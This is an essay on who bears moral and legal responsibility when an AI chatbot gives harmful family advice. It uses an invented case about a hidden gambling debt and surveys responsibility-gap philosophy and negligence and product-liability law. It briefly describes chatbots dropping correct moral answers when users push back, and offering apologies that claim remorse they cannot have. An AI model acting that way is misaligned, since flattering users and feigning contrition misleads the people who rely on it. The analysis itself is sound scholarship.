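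Others want to share responsibility between humans and machines. F. Allan Hanson argued in 2009 that responsibility for an act belongs to the whole combination of people and devices that carried it out. Floridi later proposed holding every party in a network responsible by default when their combined actions cause harm, whatever each of them intended, so that they all have a reason to take care. These proposals fit Dana's case, in which several parties shaped the advice. But people may treat responsibility as a fixed quantity. If the chatbot carries a third of the blame, the developer may feel a third less obliged to explain itself, while the chatbot's share goes to something that cannot pay or suffer. Sharing responsibility doesn't require dividing it this way, since two people who rob a bank together are each fully guilty.

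### Advice as a commitment

People expect an adviser to vouch for the advice as well as take the blame for any harm. If Dana's aunt tells her to keep the secret, Dana can ask why, and if her aunt forgot about the loan, Dana can reproach her. The philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of language on the idea that anyone who asserts something takes on a duty to defend it and to accept what follows from it. Sparrow and Flenady repeat his example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but does not grab a favourite toy and run, because she does not grasp what her words commit her to.

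Sparrow and Flenady conclude that if machines cannot be responsible, they cannot assert anything either. A machine's output then gives us no reason to believe or do anything until a person vouches for it. Someone can vouch for a weather model by checking its forecasts against the weather. Vouching for moral advice is far harder, because nobody can check by observation whether Dana should have kept quiet.

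In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to be able to make assertions. Its output must have the function of describing how things are, which may be true of some fine-tuned models, and people must be able to sanction it. Williams and Bayne explain that, on this view, a sanction requires that listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Users track its credibility and it responds, but they haven't sanctioned it, because nothing is good or bad for a thermometer.

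Dana's chatbot may have a thumbs-down button that works in much the same way. Her complaint might help change a later version, but on this view the chatbot loses nothing by it. The company can lose customers, so one might say that the company was the one speaking.

### Speaking through a machine

On the proxy account, a chatbot speaks on behalf of the people or company behind it. Nickel (2013) proposed this account in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, when the typical talking machine was a navigation system. He noticed that no engineer ever considers the directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, so in one sense the machine is their author. But he thought it absurd to hold a computer to account for what it says, so he separated authorship from responsibility. For example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and leaves the details to her. She chooses the words in the shop,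 but her father has to answer if anyone asks why she bought whole wheat.

Nickel held that responsibility for artificial speech can lie with people, with companies, or with nobody, and that laws and institutions partly decide which. He foresaw that companies would exploit this uncertainty. For example, an airline whose system sold tickets at outdated prices might say that it never intended those sales.

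Another of his examples fits the counselling app. A coffee chain pays the makers of a navigation system to route drivers past its shops. The system does not intend to deceive, but its directions are still insincere in a sense, because someone designed them to depart from what drivers reasonably expect. If the app presents "loyalty comes first" as impartial advice when its owner has told it to support family bonds, Dana has a similar complaint against the owner.

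Mitchell Green and Jan Michel developed the account further. In one of their cases, which Williams and Bayne discuss, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses what the system sends out, so it is the department that fines the driver.

Williams and Bayne raise two problems for this view. The first is that a general-purpose chatbot often has no obvious person or company on whose behalf it speaks. The police department has decided in advance to stand by its fines, but nobody at the developer has decided to stand by whatever the model says about brothers and gambling. In Dana's case, the app's owner also shaped the answer.

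The second problem, raised by Butlin and Viebahn, is that "proxy" can mean two things. One kind of proxy only reads out a statement someone else prepared, but nobody prepared the chatbot's answer. The other kind, such as a press officer who is free to improvise, is a better comparison. But a press officer makes her own claims about what her employer thinks, and others can hold her to them. If the chatbot is like her, it needs the abilities that the proxy account was meant to do without.

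### Löhr's gap

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a chatbot's commitments can differ from the company's. A speech act is something we do by speaking, like stating, promising or ordering, and it creates duties towards particular people. If you promise to mow a neighbour's lawn, you owe it to that neighbour. When a chatbot makes a false statement or breaks a promise, the user looks for someone who owes her an answer in this personal way. Löhr thinks there is often nobody, and calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

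His cases feature "Alexa 2.0", an imagined household assistant that learns its owner's habits. The manual warns that this may take a year.

- The owner orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks. Amazon owes the apology, because Alexa was only passing on the order.
- Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining. Löhr thinks it would be out of place to hold Amazon responsible.
- The owner tells Alexa to turn the oven on at six and comes home to a cold dinner. Amazon's technicians find no fault, since the device is still learning.
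- Alexa promises to buy a new product when it comes out, and fails to. Amazon cannot say why.

Löhr argues that in the last three cases the company did not make the commitment and the chatbot cannot bear it. He relies on Andreas Matthias's argument that makers cannot be blamed for what a learning machine does if they could neither predict nor control it. We must then either broaden our idea of responsibility so that some chatbots can have it, or conclude that chatbots do not really speak, which leaves us with no words for what they do. Löhr prefers to broaden the idea.

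A company that sells advice may not escape responsibility as easily as Amazon does in these cases, because much of Amazon's excuse depends on the manual. The buyer agreed to a year of mistakes about ovens, and a cold dinner gives immediate feedback. Dana agreed to nothing similar. A chatbot like hers may store notes about her, but its developer decides when to retrain the underlying model. Even if the model did learn from each user, the wife's loss might come months after the conversation, and nobody may ever report it.

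A company's responsibility also depends on what it invited people to rely on. Amazon sold a household assistant that happened to mention the weather, while the owner of a family-counselling app sells answers to questions like Dana's. A newspaper cannot predict what its advice columnist will write, but it owes a reader an explanation if the column tells her to let her sister-in-law come to ruin. The newspaper's editor at least reads the column before publishing it. A company that sells thousands of answers without reading them has taken a larger risk, and it would be odd to hold it less responsible for that reason.

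Companies can have personal duties too. Löhr accepts that Amazon owes the customer an apology for the socks, and if a company can owe that to one particular customer, it can owe Dana an explanation. Courts have also tended to reject the idea that a chatbot speaks for itself. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a medical practice liable for misrepresentations by the chatbot on its website, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. Löhr could reply that legal liability is a separate matter. But he already accepts that companies are responsible for defective products and racist output, so the gap is narrower than his examples suggest.

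Perhaps nobody holds the view expressed in the chatbot's advice to Dana. The developer may have no opinion about whether loyalty to a brother outweighs warning his wife. It would be strange to say that the developer told Dana that loyalty comes first, or to accuse it of changing its mind when the chatbot tells the next user the opposite. The developer is still responsible for offering a system that gives such advice.

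Löhr's focus on duties between speaker and listener also leaves out the person with the most serious complaint. He writes that normally only the person addressed may hold a speaker to what was said. The chatbot addressed Dana, not the wife, who lost the money. The wife can complain to Dana and the companies because they exposed her to harm, whether or not she was part of the conversation.

His dilemma has defenders on both sides. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, recommends loosening our theories of assertion until some version fits machines. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot understand cause and effect, so they cannot understand other minds, and so they cannot perform speech acts. The argument depends on its first step, a claim about what models can learn, which experiments could refute.

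There are also positions in between. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. Her answer is close to an assertion but doesn't yet meet all the conditions for one, so they call it proto-assertion. Leighton (2025) similarly holds that language models are sensitive to the norms of conversation but cannot take responsibility for following them. On either view, the chatbot gave an answer that functioned as advice without taking on any commitment, much as a satnav does when people say it "told" them where to turn.

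### Who can stand behind moral advice

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the value of moral advice depends on its source as well as its content. He imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. With aggressive treatment, Zack would probably live another decade in reduced health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it recommends, and sleeps soundly.

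Sparrow expects readers to find Adam shallow, but not Brian, who uses an app to calculate compound interest, or Charles, who trusts a good mechanic with his car. A calculation is the same whoever does it, but Adam's dilemma is his own, and any remorse he feels will be about his decision.

Sparrow thinks the most valuable moral advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice and whose life gives weight to her words. She can "stand behind" them, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Another person might say the same thing glibly and deserve no attention. A machine has no life of this kind, and no face or voice to show us whether it is serious or glib, so at best it can advise us as a book does.

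A book can still be useful, and Sparrow accepts that anyone can usefully explain a moral theory or suggest a new way of looking at a problem. If the chatbot had written, "Your sister-in-law is about to sign for a debt without knowing about the gambling," Dana would have had an excellent reason to speak up, just as she would if she had read it in an anonymous note. But the chatbot lacks the authority to be believed when it says, without giving a reason, that loyalty comes first. Dana's aunt might have that authority if she once kept a similar secret and saw what came of it. The chatbot can summarise what many such people have written, but it has no such experience itself.

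The argument also sets a demanding standard for human advisers. Many of them speak glibly, and readers trust advice columnists whose faces they have never seen and whose lives they know only from the column. Sparrow's distinction still helps explain how a reason, which Dana can examine for herself, differs from a verdict given without reasons, which she has to take on someone's authority.

Suppose Dana goes back to the chatbot after the wife has lost her money, and it writes that it is deeply sorry, that it should have considered the loan, and that it will be more careful in future. The admission about the loan could help Dana, because it identifies what the advice left out. But it is poor evidence that the chatbot has recognised a mistake, since models often give up even correct moral answers when a user pushes back. If Dana had warned the wife and then complained that this had split the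 family, the chatbot might have given an equally sincere-sounding apology.

When the chatbot says it is "deeply sorry", it claims a remorse that Sparrow thinks a machine cannot have and that nobody can currently verify. Its promise to be more careful is even weaker, because it may not remember the promise in the next conversation and cannot retrain itself to keep it. Only the developer can change how the model answers the next person with a brother like Dana's. The apology also goes to the wrong person, because the wife was never in the conversation. If she wants someone to explain what happened, put it right and feel bad about it, she will have to ask Dana, her husband or the people who run the companies.

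## Whether anyone is responsible when no one could foresee the answer

Suppose the wife goes to the people who run the companies, and they tell her that nobody could have known what the chatbot would write to Dana. They may well be right, since no employee wrote or read the answer, and Dana might have received a different one an hour later. If people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, the companies seem to have an excuse.

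Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, turned this excuse into an argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap is a case in which someone would normally be responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The philosopher John Danaher has called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (The Irish Times, 2023), but it started a large debate. Philosophers still disagree about whether such gaps exist, whether they are new and whether anyone can close them, as Ann-Katrien Oimann noted in the programme for *Beyond Responsibility*, an FAU workshop held in Erlangen in April 2026.

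### Matthias's argument

In outline, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee what it will do.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can foresee or control what it does in a particular case.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. So in such a case nobody is responsible.

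Matthias supports the first premise by describing how responsibility for an ordinary machine passes from its maker to its user. The manual describes what the machine will do, and whoever then switches it on accepts responsibility for that. For everyday objects, common expectations take the place of a manual. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is himself responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

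Learning machines have no such manual. Matthias describes elevators that study the traffic in a building and adjust themselves to shorten the waits. He imagines one that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making the executive miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the average wait will eventually approach the minimum. But it could not have predicted this wait, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such a system learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works. If it uses a neural network, what it has learned is spread over many numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules.

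Matthias does not defend the third premise, but the previous section gave reasons to accept it for today's chatbots.

Dana's case seems to fit, because the developer's engineers could not look inside the model and find a rule that ranks a brother's secret above his wife's savings. The app's owner knew even less about the model. But the elevator kept learning after it was sold, whereas a chatbot's developer usually decides when the underlying model changes and can test the same version that Dana will use. In her case, the argument has to rest instead on the fact that nobody can read the model's rules or test it on every family quarrel in advance.

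### One bad answer and a thousand

A developer can predict roughly how many bad answers a chatbot will give without being able to predict whether Dana's will be one of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot answers ten million moral questions a day and that one answer in 10,000 contains a serious error, such as overlooking a fact like the loan. Dana's chance of a bad answer is 0.01%, but the developer should expect about 1,000 bad answers that day. If the errors occur independently, the total will fall between 900 and 1,100 on almost every day of the year.

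Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote. He supposes that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, and replies that such a figure is "not a guarantee against errors of the machine", so it does not help settle who is responsible.

The developer cannot know from the figure who will be hurt, but people are often responsible for harms to victims they could not have named. A drunk driver cannot foresee which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit one at all. A dairy that skips pasteurisation cannot foresee which customer will fall ill. If Matthias's first premise requires foresight of the particular harm, it absurdly excuses both of them. The premise is much more plausible if it requires only foresight of the kind of harm, but the developer in the example meets that requirement.

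How much a developer foresees also depends on which questions it tests. If a model makes a serious error on one moral question in 10,000, a developer that tests 1,000 random questions has about a 90% chance of finding no serious error, and it might sincerely believe that there are none. It would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But errors may cluster. Suppose that one question in 100 is like Dana's, about keeping a secret from someone who is about to lose money by it, and that the model gets one in 100 of those wrong and makes no other serious errors. The overall rate is still one in 10,000, but the developer needs only about 300 questions of that kind for a 95% chance of finding the fault. An error that seems unforeseeable may therefore be one that the developer would probably have found by testing the right kind of question.

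Developers can also influence which kinds of errors their systems make. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, which its designers made lean towards false alarms because telling a sick patient that she is healthy is the worse mistake. A chatbot's developer could likewise make it mention more often what a third party could lose, even if some of these warnings were needless. The developer could hardly make that choice without foreseeing the kinds of mistake involved.

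### Careless risks and reasonable ones

Someone can foresee a harm without being to blame for it. A vaccine's maker may know that a few people in every million will react badly and still be right to sell it. Whether the developer is to blame for the 1,000 bad answers depends on whether it was reasonable to offer the chatbot with that error rate, and on what the developer did to reduce it.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, builds an objection on this point with the example of an engineer who sends out a new self-driving vehicle. Once it leaves, she cannot control it or predict precisely what it will do, and she has made no effort to identify the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. Matthias's second premise is true of her, yet she is plainly responsible because she should have taken more care.

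Königs then presents believers in the gap with a dilemma. They can say that a machine's autonomy excuses even negligent, reckless or malicious people, which is very hard to accept. Or they can say that it excuses only people who took due care, but then they must describe a situation in which careful people would be to blame for what an ordinary machine did but not for what an autonomous one did. He does not rule out such situations, but he thinks nobody has specified one.

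In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Champagne replies that Königs has not taken autonomy seriously. If a machine really makes its own decisions, even the most careful engineer could not limit what it does, just as parents cannot limit what their adult children do. We call a manufacturer negligent because we can trace the harm to something it did or failed to do, which would be impossible with a truly autonomous robot.

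This reply may work for Champagne's robots, but Dana's chatbot is different. He writes that only strict autonomy, which resembles free will, produces responsibility gaps, and that a robot is not truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input in the particular deed. The chatbot's developer chose the training material and the rules for rating answers, and the counselling app's owner added an instruction about family bonds. The chatbot is therefore not autonomous enough to create a gap by Champagne's test. Even with his robots, someone decided to release them. Champagne suggests that we refrain from releasing such machines, or demand beforehand that the people who release them answer for the results.

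Matthias made a similar concession in another footnote, where he wrote that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators of this type if it had not properly advertised their dangers. He called this "a different point". A defender of the gap could build on the distinction. Two developers might be equally careless, but one might be lucky enough that nobody acts on its chatbot's bad answers. If they are to blame only for carelessness, they are equally to blame, and the wife's loss does not add to the blame. She could then complain about the company's testing, as any member of the public could, but nobody would have to answer to her in particular.

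Most people don't treat careless drivers this way. If two men drive home drunk and one of them hits a child, both may have shown the same disregard for other people, but only the one who hit the child owes the parents anything. Similarly, a developer that skipped the 300 test questions is answerable to everyone its product put at risk, and owes something more to the people it harmed.

A responsibility gap can also be partial. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories let us assign and how much strong intuitions call for. A company that was slightly careless about testing deserves slight blame, but the wife has lost her savings. She may feel that this is far too little blame for what happened to her, and pointing to the company's carelessness does not remove that complaint.

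### If everyone took care

Suppose instead that the developer did everything one could reasonably ask. It tested questions about family secrets, corrected the faults it found and warned its customers about the rest. The app's owner also checked its own instruction, but Dana still received a bad answer.

When no one could foresee an AI system's answer, some philosophers would call the resulting harm an accident. Sebastian Köhler and his colleagues hold that a responsibility gap requires more than the lack of a culprit. According to Da Silva, they also require that it seem fitting to hold someone to account. When a storm destroys a house despite every precaution, the owner may want someone to blame, but nobody thinks that a responsible party is missing. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps, because either no one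 is to blame for the harm or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame.

Huzeyfe Demirtas gives the example of a soldier who takes all reasonable precautions before shooting an arrow into a war zone, but whose shot leads to someone's death. The soldier is not responsible for the death, and nobody thinks archery created a new moral problem. Champagne, who reports the example, objects that an arrow can only go astray, whereas an autonomous machine can choose a different target while working exactly as its makers intended. He compares such a machine to the cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which is loaded with little cowboys who might choose their own direction. This difference is real, but it means that someone who fires a weapon that might choose its own target needs a better reason to fire than an ordinary archer does.

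An error also becomes harder to call an accident the more often it happens. The first time a chatbot overlooks someone's savings, its developer may be surprised. On the figures above, it will have happened about 30,000 times by the end of the first month. The developer may not know this, because people like the wife are never in the conversation and can't give feedback. But a company that has no means of hearing from the people its product harms can't claim to be surprised indefinitely.

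Königs adds that even if there are responsibility gaps, they need not worry us much. He argues that people would still have an incentive to make machines safe, because they could be blamed for negligence or recklessness. Champagne thinks this position contradicts itself, because a responsibility gap means that responsibility is missing where we need it, so it cannot be harmless.

The dispute is partly about the definition of "gap". Königs defines a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible because the system acted autonomously, which leaves open whether it matters that nobody is responsible. He notes that if the definition also required that someone ought to be responsible, his claim would be that there are no gaps. The disagreement about incentives is more substantial. Königs's position on incentives assumes that outsiders can tell a careful company from a careless one, but a developer's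 test results are usually on its own computers. If nobody else can see them, a careless company can present its errors as accidents, so it has less reason to be careful.

One could also think the problem is serious but that "responsibility gap" is the wrong name for it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp say that designers should build autonomous machines so that their risks are morally acceptable, and call a failure to do so a "control gap". In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. This approach shifts attention from the single answer to the error rate, which is the one a company can change. It helps the wife less, because a risk is judged acceptable on balance, across everyone who uses the chatbot, and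 she was not one of the people it helped.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child, and discussed the peculiar regret such a driver would feel. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the case to argue that someone can owe an answer for a harm without having done anything wrong. We would think badly of the driver if he called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him what happened and what he did to avoid it, and he owes them a reply, even if it is only that he did his best and failed.

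Kiener calls this strict answerability. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they were not at fault and did not foresee the particular event. He bases this on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after we fail to act on it. A father who ought to take his children to the beach today but can't should take them tomorrow, make it up to them, or at least apologise. The driver can't undo the accident, so the next best thing is to answer to the parents.

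This resembles strict liability in law, which can make people pay or suffer a penalty regardless of fault. But Kiener's driver can escape blame by showing that he took care, though he still has a duty to explain himself.

If Kiener is right, Matthias's first premise is false of answerability, even if it is true of blame. If a different answer would have led Dana to speak, the developer and the app's owner both contributed to her silence. Both also had a duty to guard against advice that ruins people, so both owe the wife an answer, as do many of the people who work for them. Kiener concludes that AI produces too much responsibility, which is also a problem. The wife can't question hundreds of people, and it would be unfair to pick a few arbitrarily.

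His other proposal can help with this. He and the philosopher David Enoch have argued that people can sometimes take responsibility by declaring that they do, somewhat as they create a duty by making a promise. Others doubt that anyone can become responsible just by announcing it. Kiener answers that, given strict answerability, the person already owed an answer, along with many others, so the declaration does not have to create responsibility from nothing. By making it, she allows the victim to question her without treating her unfairly. In Dana's case, the head of the counselling app could write to the wife, "This was our product, and you can bring your questions to me." Kiener (2025) has since developed both proposals in a book.

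Some philosophers will object that their concern was always blame, not answerability, and that the gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that a lack of responsibility is a gap only where someone needs it to be filled. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but nobody needs anyone to be. He asks what victims would still need blame for if they could reliably get answers. When the answers reveal a fault, blame can follow. The philosopher Daniel Tigard had already suggested that giving reasons could deal with some apparent gaps in accountability. But an explanation does not restore lost savings, and Da Silva writes that explaining a state of affairs may not be enough where people need redress.

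"I did my best, but I failed" means a lot from the driver, who will remember the child for the rest of his life, but little from a company's press office, which could send the same words to anyone. Kiener allows an answer to be short, and for the driver that seems right. A company's answer is worth having only if it includes something the wife could check, such as whether the developer had tested questions like Dana's, how often the model got them wrong and what has changed since.

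Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point, accepting that in many cases nobody is to blame for what an autonomous system does. He rejects several proposed remedies, including new liability laws and blaming the machine, because he thinks they only work around the problem. But he thinks people can be responsible, in a sense, for what others do, and that computing professionals can be responsible in this way for the systems they design. Their agency is bound up with what the system does, which he calls moral entanglement, so they ought to take responsibility for the harm even though they do not deserve blame for it. Goetze thus gives the professionals a duty to come forward, whereas Kiener holds that the wife is already entitled to an answer.

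Goetze worries that computing professionals will accept praise for their systems but decline to put right the harm those systems cause. It is fair to check companies for the same inconsistency. If the company behind the counselling app advertises the marriages the app has saved, it claims a connection to answers that nobody there wrote or foresaw, so it can't disown the answer to Dana for that reason.

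His proposal is less clear about who is entangled. The engineer who designed how the model learns from rated answers surely is. It is harder to say whether a colleague who made the model run faster is, or someone who left the company two years before Dana wrote to the chatbot.

### Many hands

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, the assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship's design made matters worse. The chapter uses the disaster to illustrate the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to tell who is responsible for what. This differs from a responsibility gap because several people were responsible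 for the disaster, and the difficulty was working out how much each had to answer for.

Something similar may have happened with the chatbot's advice. A data worker, paid to compare sample answers, preferred the ones that sounded kind to the person asking. An engineer used thousands of such ratings to adjust the model. A manager released it on schedule, before the tests on family questions were finished. Then the app's owner added its instruction to "support family bonds". Together these steps produced the advice to keep quiet, though perhaps none of them would have done so alone.

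They do not all seem equally responsible. Kiener assumes everyone involved in developing or using an AI system has some duty to guard against its typical harms. That seems too hard on the data worker, who may have had a minute for each pair of answers and no idea what product they were for. Kiener can soften this conclusion, because he thinks people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it can be right to approach them first. The manager knew the tests were unfinished and could have waited, so the wife should take her questions to the manager long before she takes them to the data worker.

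A company can also make a decision that none of its members supports, through the same problem with majority voting that affected Dana's three relatives. Da Silva describes a committee that imposes a pay cut every member would have opposed. A release committee could approve a chatbot this way if it voted separately on whether the chatbot was accurate enough, fair enough and safe enough, and every member could truthfully say afterwards that she had opposed the release.

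In such a case it makes more sense to hold the company responsible than its individual employees. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI is always one of these two older problems, many hands or the responsibility of groups. That may be too sweeping, because Königs's negligent engineer works alone and her vehicle still behaves unpredictably. But it fits Dana's case, and holding companies responsible also makes Kiener's abundance easier to manage. The wife can put her questions to two companies, and each can find out which of its employees knew what. The company can then answer for the data worker without exposing him to her anger.

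### Dividing responsibility between the developer and the deployer

The remaining question is how to divide responsibility between the two companies. Blog of the APA (2023), published by the American Philosophical Association, notes that it is difficult to make a clear case for holding either the institution that deployed a system or its developers accountable, or for any particular split between them. Part of the difficulty is factual, and an experiment could reduce it by putting Dana's question to the model 1,000 times with the app's instruction and 1,000 times without it, then comparing the answers.

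Suppose the model overlooks the loan 10 times without the instruction and 200 times with it. Then the instruction made a bad answer twenty times as likely, and the app's owner could have discovered this in an afternoon. If the model overlooked the loan 200 times either way, the instruction made no difference, and most of the responsibility would shift to the developer. Even in the first case, the developer bears some responsibility, because it sells its model to businesses that add their own instructions and should have expected some of them to ask for something as innocent as supporting family bonds. It is risky to sell a model that drops a warning about someone's savings because of three words.

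On the first set of results, the positions divide responsibility as follows.

| Position | Developer | Owner of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Not responsible for the answer, but perhaps for selling the model without describing its dangers | Not responsible, if it could not foresee what its instruction would do |
| Königs | To blame if it failed to take reasonable care in testing, including tests with typical instructions | To blame if it added the instruction without checking the effect |
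| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | Indirectly to blame if the model's risks were unacceptable; otherwise the loss is blameless | Indirectly to blame if its design choices made the risk unacceptable |
| Kiener | Owes the wife an answer, even if it took every care | Owes her one too, and she may reasonably ask it first |
| Goetze | Its professionals should take responsibility, whether or not they are to blame | So should the people who designed the app, though an owner who merely bought it is a harder case |

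Königs's position gives the best account of blame in this case, because it bases blame on what each company could have found out but didn't. Kiener's is the better account of what the companies owe the wife before anyone knows whether they were careless. The two positions are compatible, but in practice the companies have to meet the obligation Kiener describes first, because she can't judge the care they took until they tell her about it.

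What each company could have found out depends heavily on what the developer told the app's owner. Suppose the developer advertised an overall rate of one serious error in 10,000 answers, and the app receives 200 questions a day. The owner would expect a bad answer about every 50 days. But if a tenth of the questions are about family secrets, where the model fails once in 100 answers, the app will give a bad answer about every five days, even before the owner adds any instructions. An owner who relied on the overall rate has a partial excuse that the developer, which had the figure for family secrets, lacks.

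Matthias's idea of the manual is still useful here. A developer could tell its customers that the model sometimes ignores a third party's money when someone asks about a family secret, and that instructions to favour the family make this much worse. A customer who read that and added the instruction anyway would take over most of the responsibility for what followed, like the man with the candle. Without such a warning, the developer is closer to a manufacturer whose candles sometimes explode. If one company both trains the model and runs the app, it has no one to give the manual to, and both columns of the table apply to it.

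In 2023 The Irish Times asked Matthias how to close the responsibility gap he had named. He focused on power more than foresight, saying that society would have to take on technology giants such as Google and Apple, and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

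## Legal liability for harmful advice

To win a lawsuit against the companies, the wife would have to prove every element of a legal claim. The court would not have to decide whether responsibility gaps exist.

Her most likely claims are negligence and product liability. For negligence, she must show that a company owed her a duty to take care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. For product liability, she usually doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she must show that the company supplied a defective product and that the defect caused a kind of damage the law recognises. The details differ between countries and US states, but she would face similar difficulties in most of them.

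### Negligence

An American case about a much worse harm shows how a court might find a duty. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The company argued that it had no special relationship with the boy, but the judge held that it could still owe a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. At that stage a judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the company had done anything wrong.

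The wife could argue that the counselling app created a foreseeable risk to people like her. But she has lost only money, and courts are much less willing to find a duty to protect someone from purely financial loss. In a 1931 New York case about a lender who had relied on a careless audit, Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A chatbot that advises millions of people raises the same worry.

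Under an exception for careless advice, an adviser can owe compensation for financial loss to someone it expected to rely on what it said. Dana relied on the advice but lost nothing. The exception doesn't help the wife, who lost her savings, because she never saw the advice and so didn't rely on it.

A closer precedent is *Biakanja v. Irving*, a 1958 California case. A notary botched a will, so the intended heir received only an eighth of the estate. The court let the heir sue the notary, even though the notary had been working for the man who died. The wife could say that Dana, too, was asking partly for someone else's sake. The companies would reply that the whole purpose of a will is to benefit the heir, whereas they had offered to help Dana.

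If the wife overcomes this obstacle and proves carelessness, perhaps by showing that the app's owner never tested its instruction to "support family bonds", she must then prove causation, which has two parts. The factual part is whether Dana would have warned the wife if the chatbot had answered differently. Dana could testify that she would have, but a court may suspect that hindsight has influenced her testimony, especially if she was leaning towards silence before she asked the chatbot.

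The other part is whether the answer is closely enough linked to the loss. Courts often treat another person's free and informed decision as breaking the chain of causation, and here Dana kept quiet, the brother hid his gambling, and the wife signed. The main exception covers decisions that the defendant had a duty to guard against. In the 1948 English case *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator left a client's house unlocked and had to pay for what a thief took. The wife's best argument is that the chatbot had recommended Dana's silence. The companies would answer that Dana asked for an opinion and was free to reject it.

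Dana is probably safe from a lawsuit, since the law rarely requires one adult to warn another about a bad bargain. The wife has a much better claim against her husband, who let her sign while hiding what he had done, but he has no savings left to pay her.

### When the harm is a changed moral view

Suppose instead that Dana uses the app for a year and comes to believe that loyalty always outweighs honesty. She starts covering for friends who cheat on their partners, and later regrets using the app. She has no legal claim for the change in her moral views. Courts award compensation for bodily injury, diagnosed psychiatric illness, property damage and some financial losses, but not for acquiring worse values. To award damages, a judge would have to decide which moral view Dana ought to have held, and a rule allowing such claims would also expose preachers and novelists to lawsuits.

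A change in a user's outlook can still matter legally if it leads to a recognised harm. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father says that the words "eudaimonia" (ancient Greek for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and believes these conversations convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law, which filed the suit in October 2026, is seeking to hold OpenAI responsible for the boy's death, not for his beliefs. The family will have to show that the conversations changed what he believed and that this led to his death. Both are allegations so far, and the second will be hard to prove.

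### Is an answer a product?

Under product liability, a plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness, but courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms when picking wild mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. The court held that the information in the book was not a product.

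The judge in *Garcia* distinguished the app's design from the content expressed in it. Garcia objected to what the characters said to her son, but she also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from design defects like these rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

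This distinction is hard to apply to moral advice. "Loyalty comes first" is an idea, but the instruction to support family bonds is a design choice, and so is training a model on ratings that favour kindness to the person asking. Every answer results from such choices, so a lawyer could describe almost any bad advice as a design defect. A court would abolish the exception for ideas if it accepted this argument, but would leave chatbots that give advice with very little product liability if it rejected it. The wife's case is most plausible if she can show that the model overlooks other people's money across many conversations, because that would be a fault in the system and not just an opinion she dislikes.

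The fact that she never used the app matters less in product liability. The *Garcia* order cites a Florida decision that extended liability to bystanders whom a product foreseeably injures. For example, a car's defective brakes can injure a pedestrian. But that injury is physical, and American courts generally do not allow strict product liability for purely financial loss.

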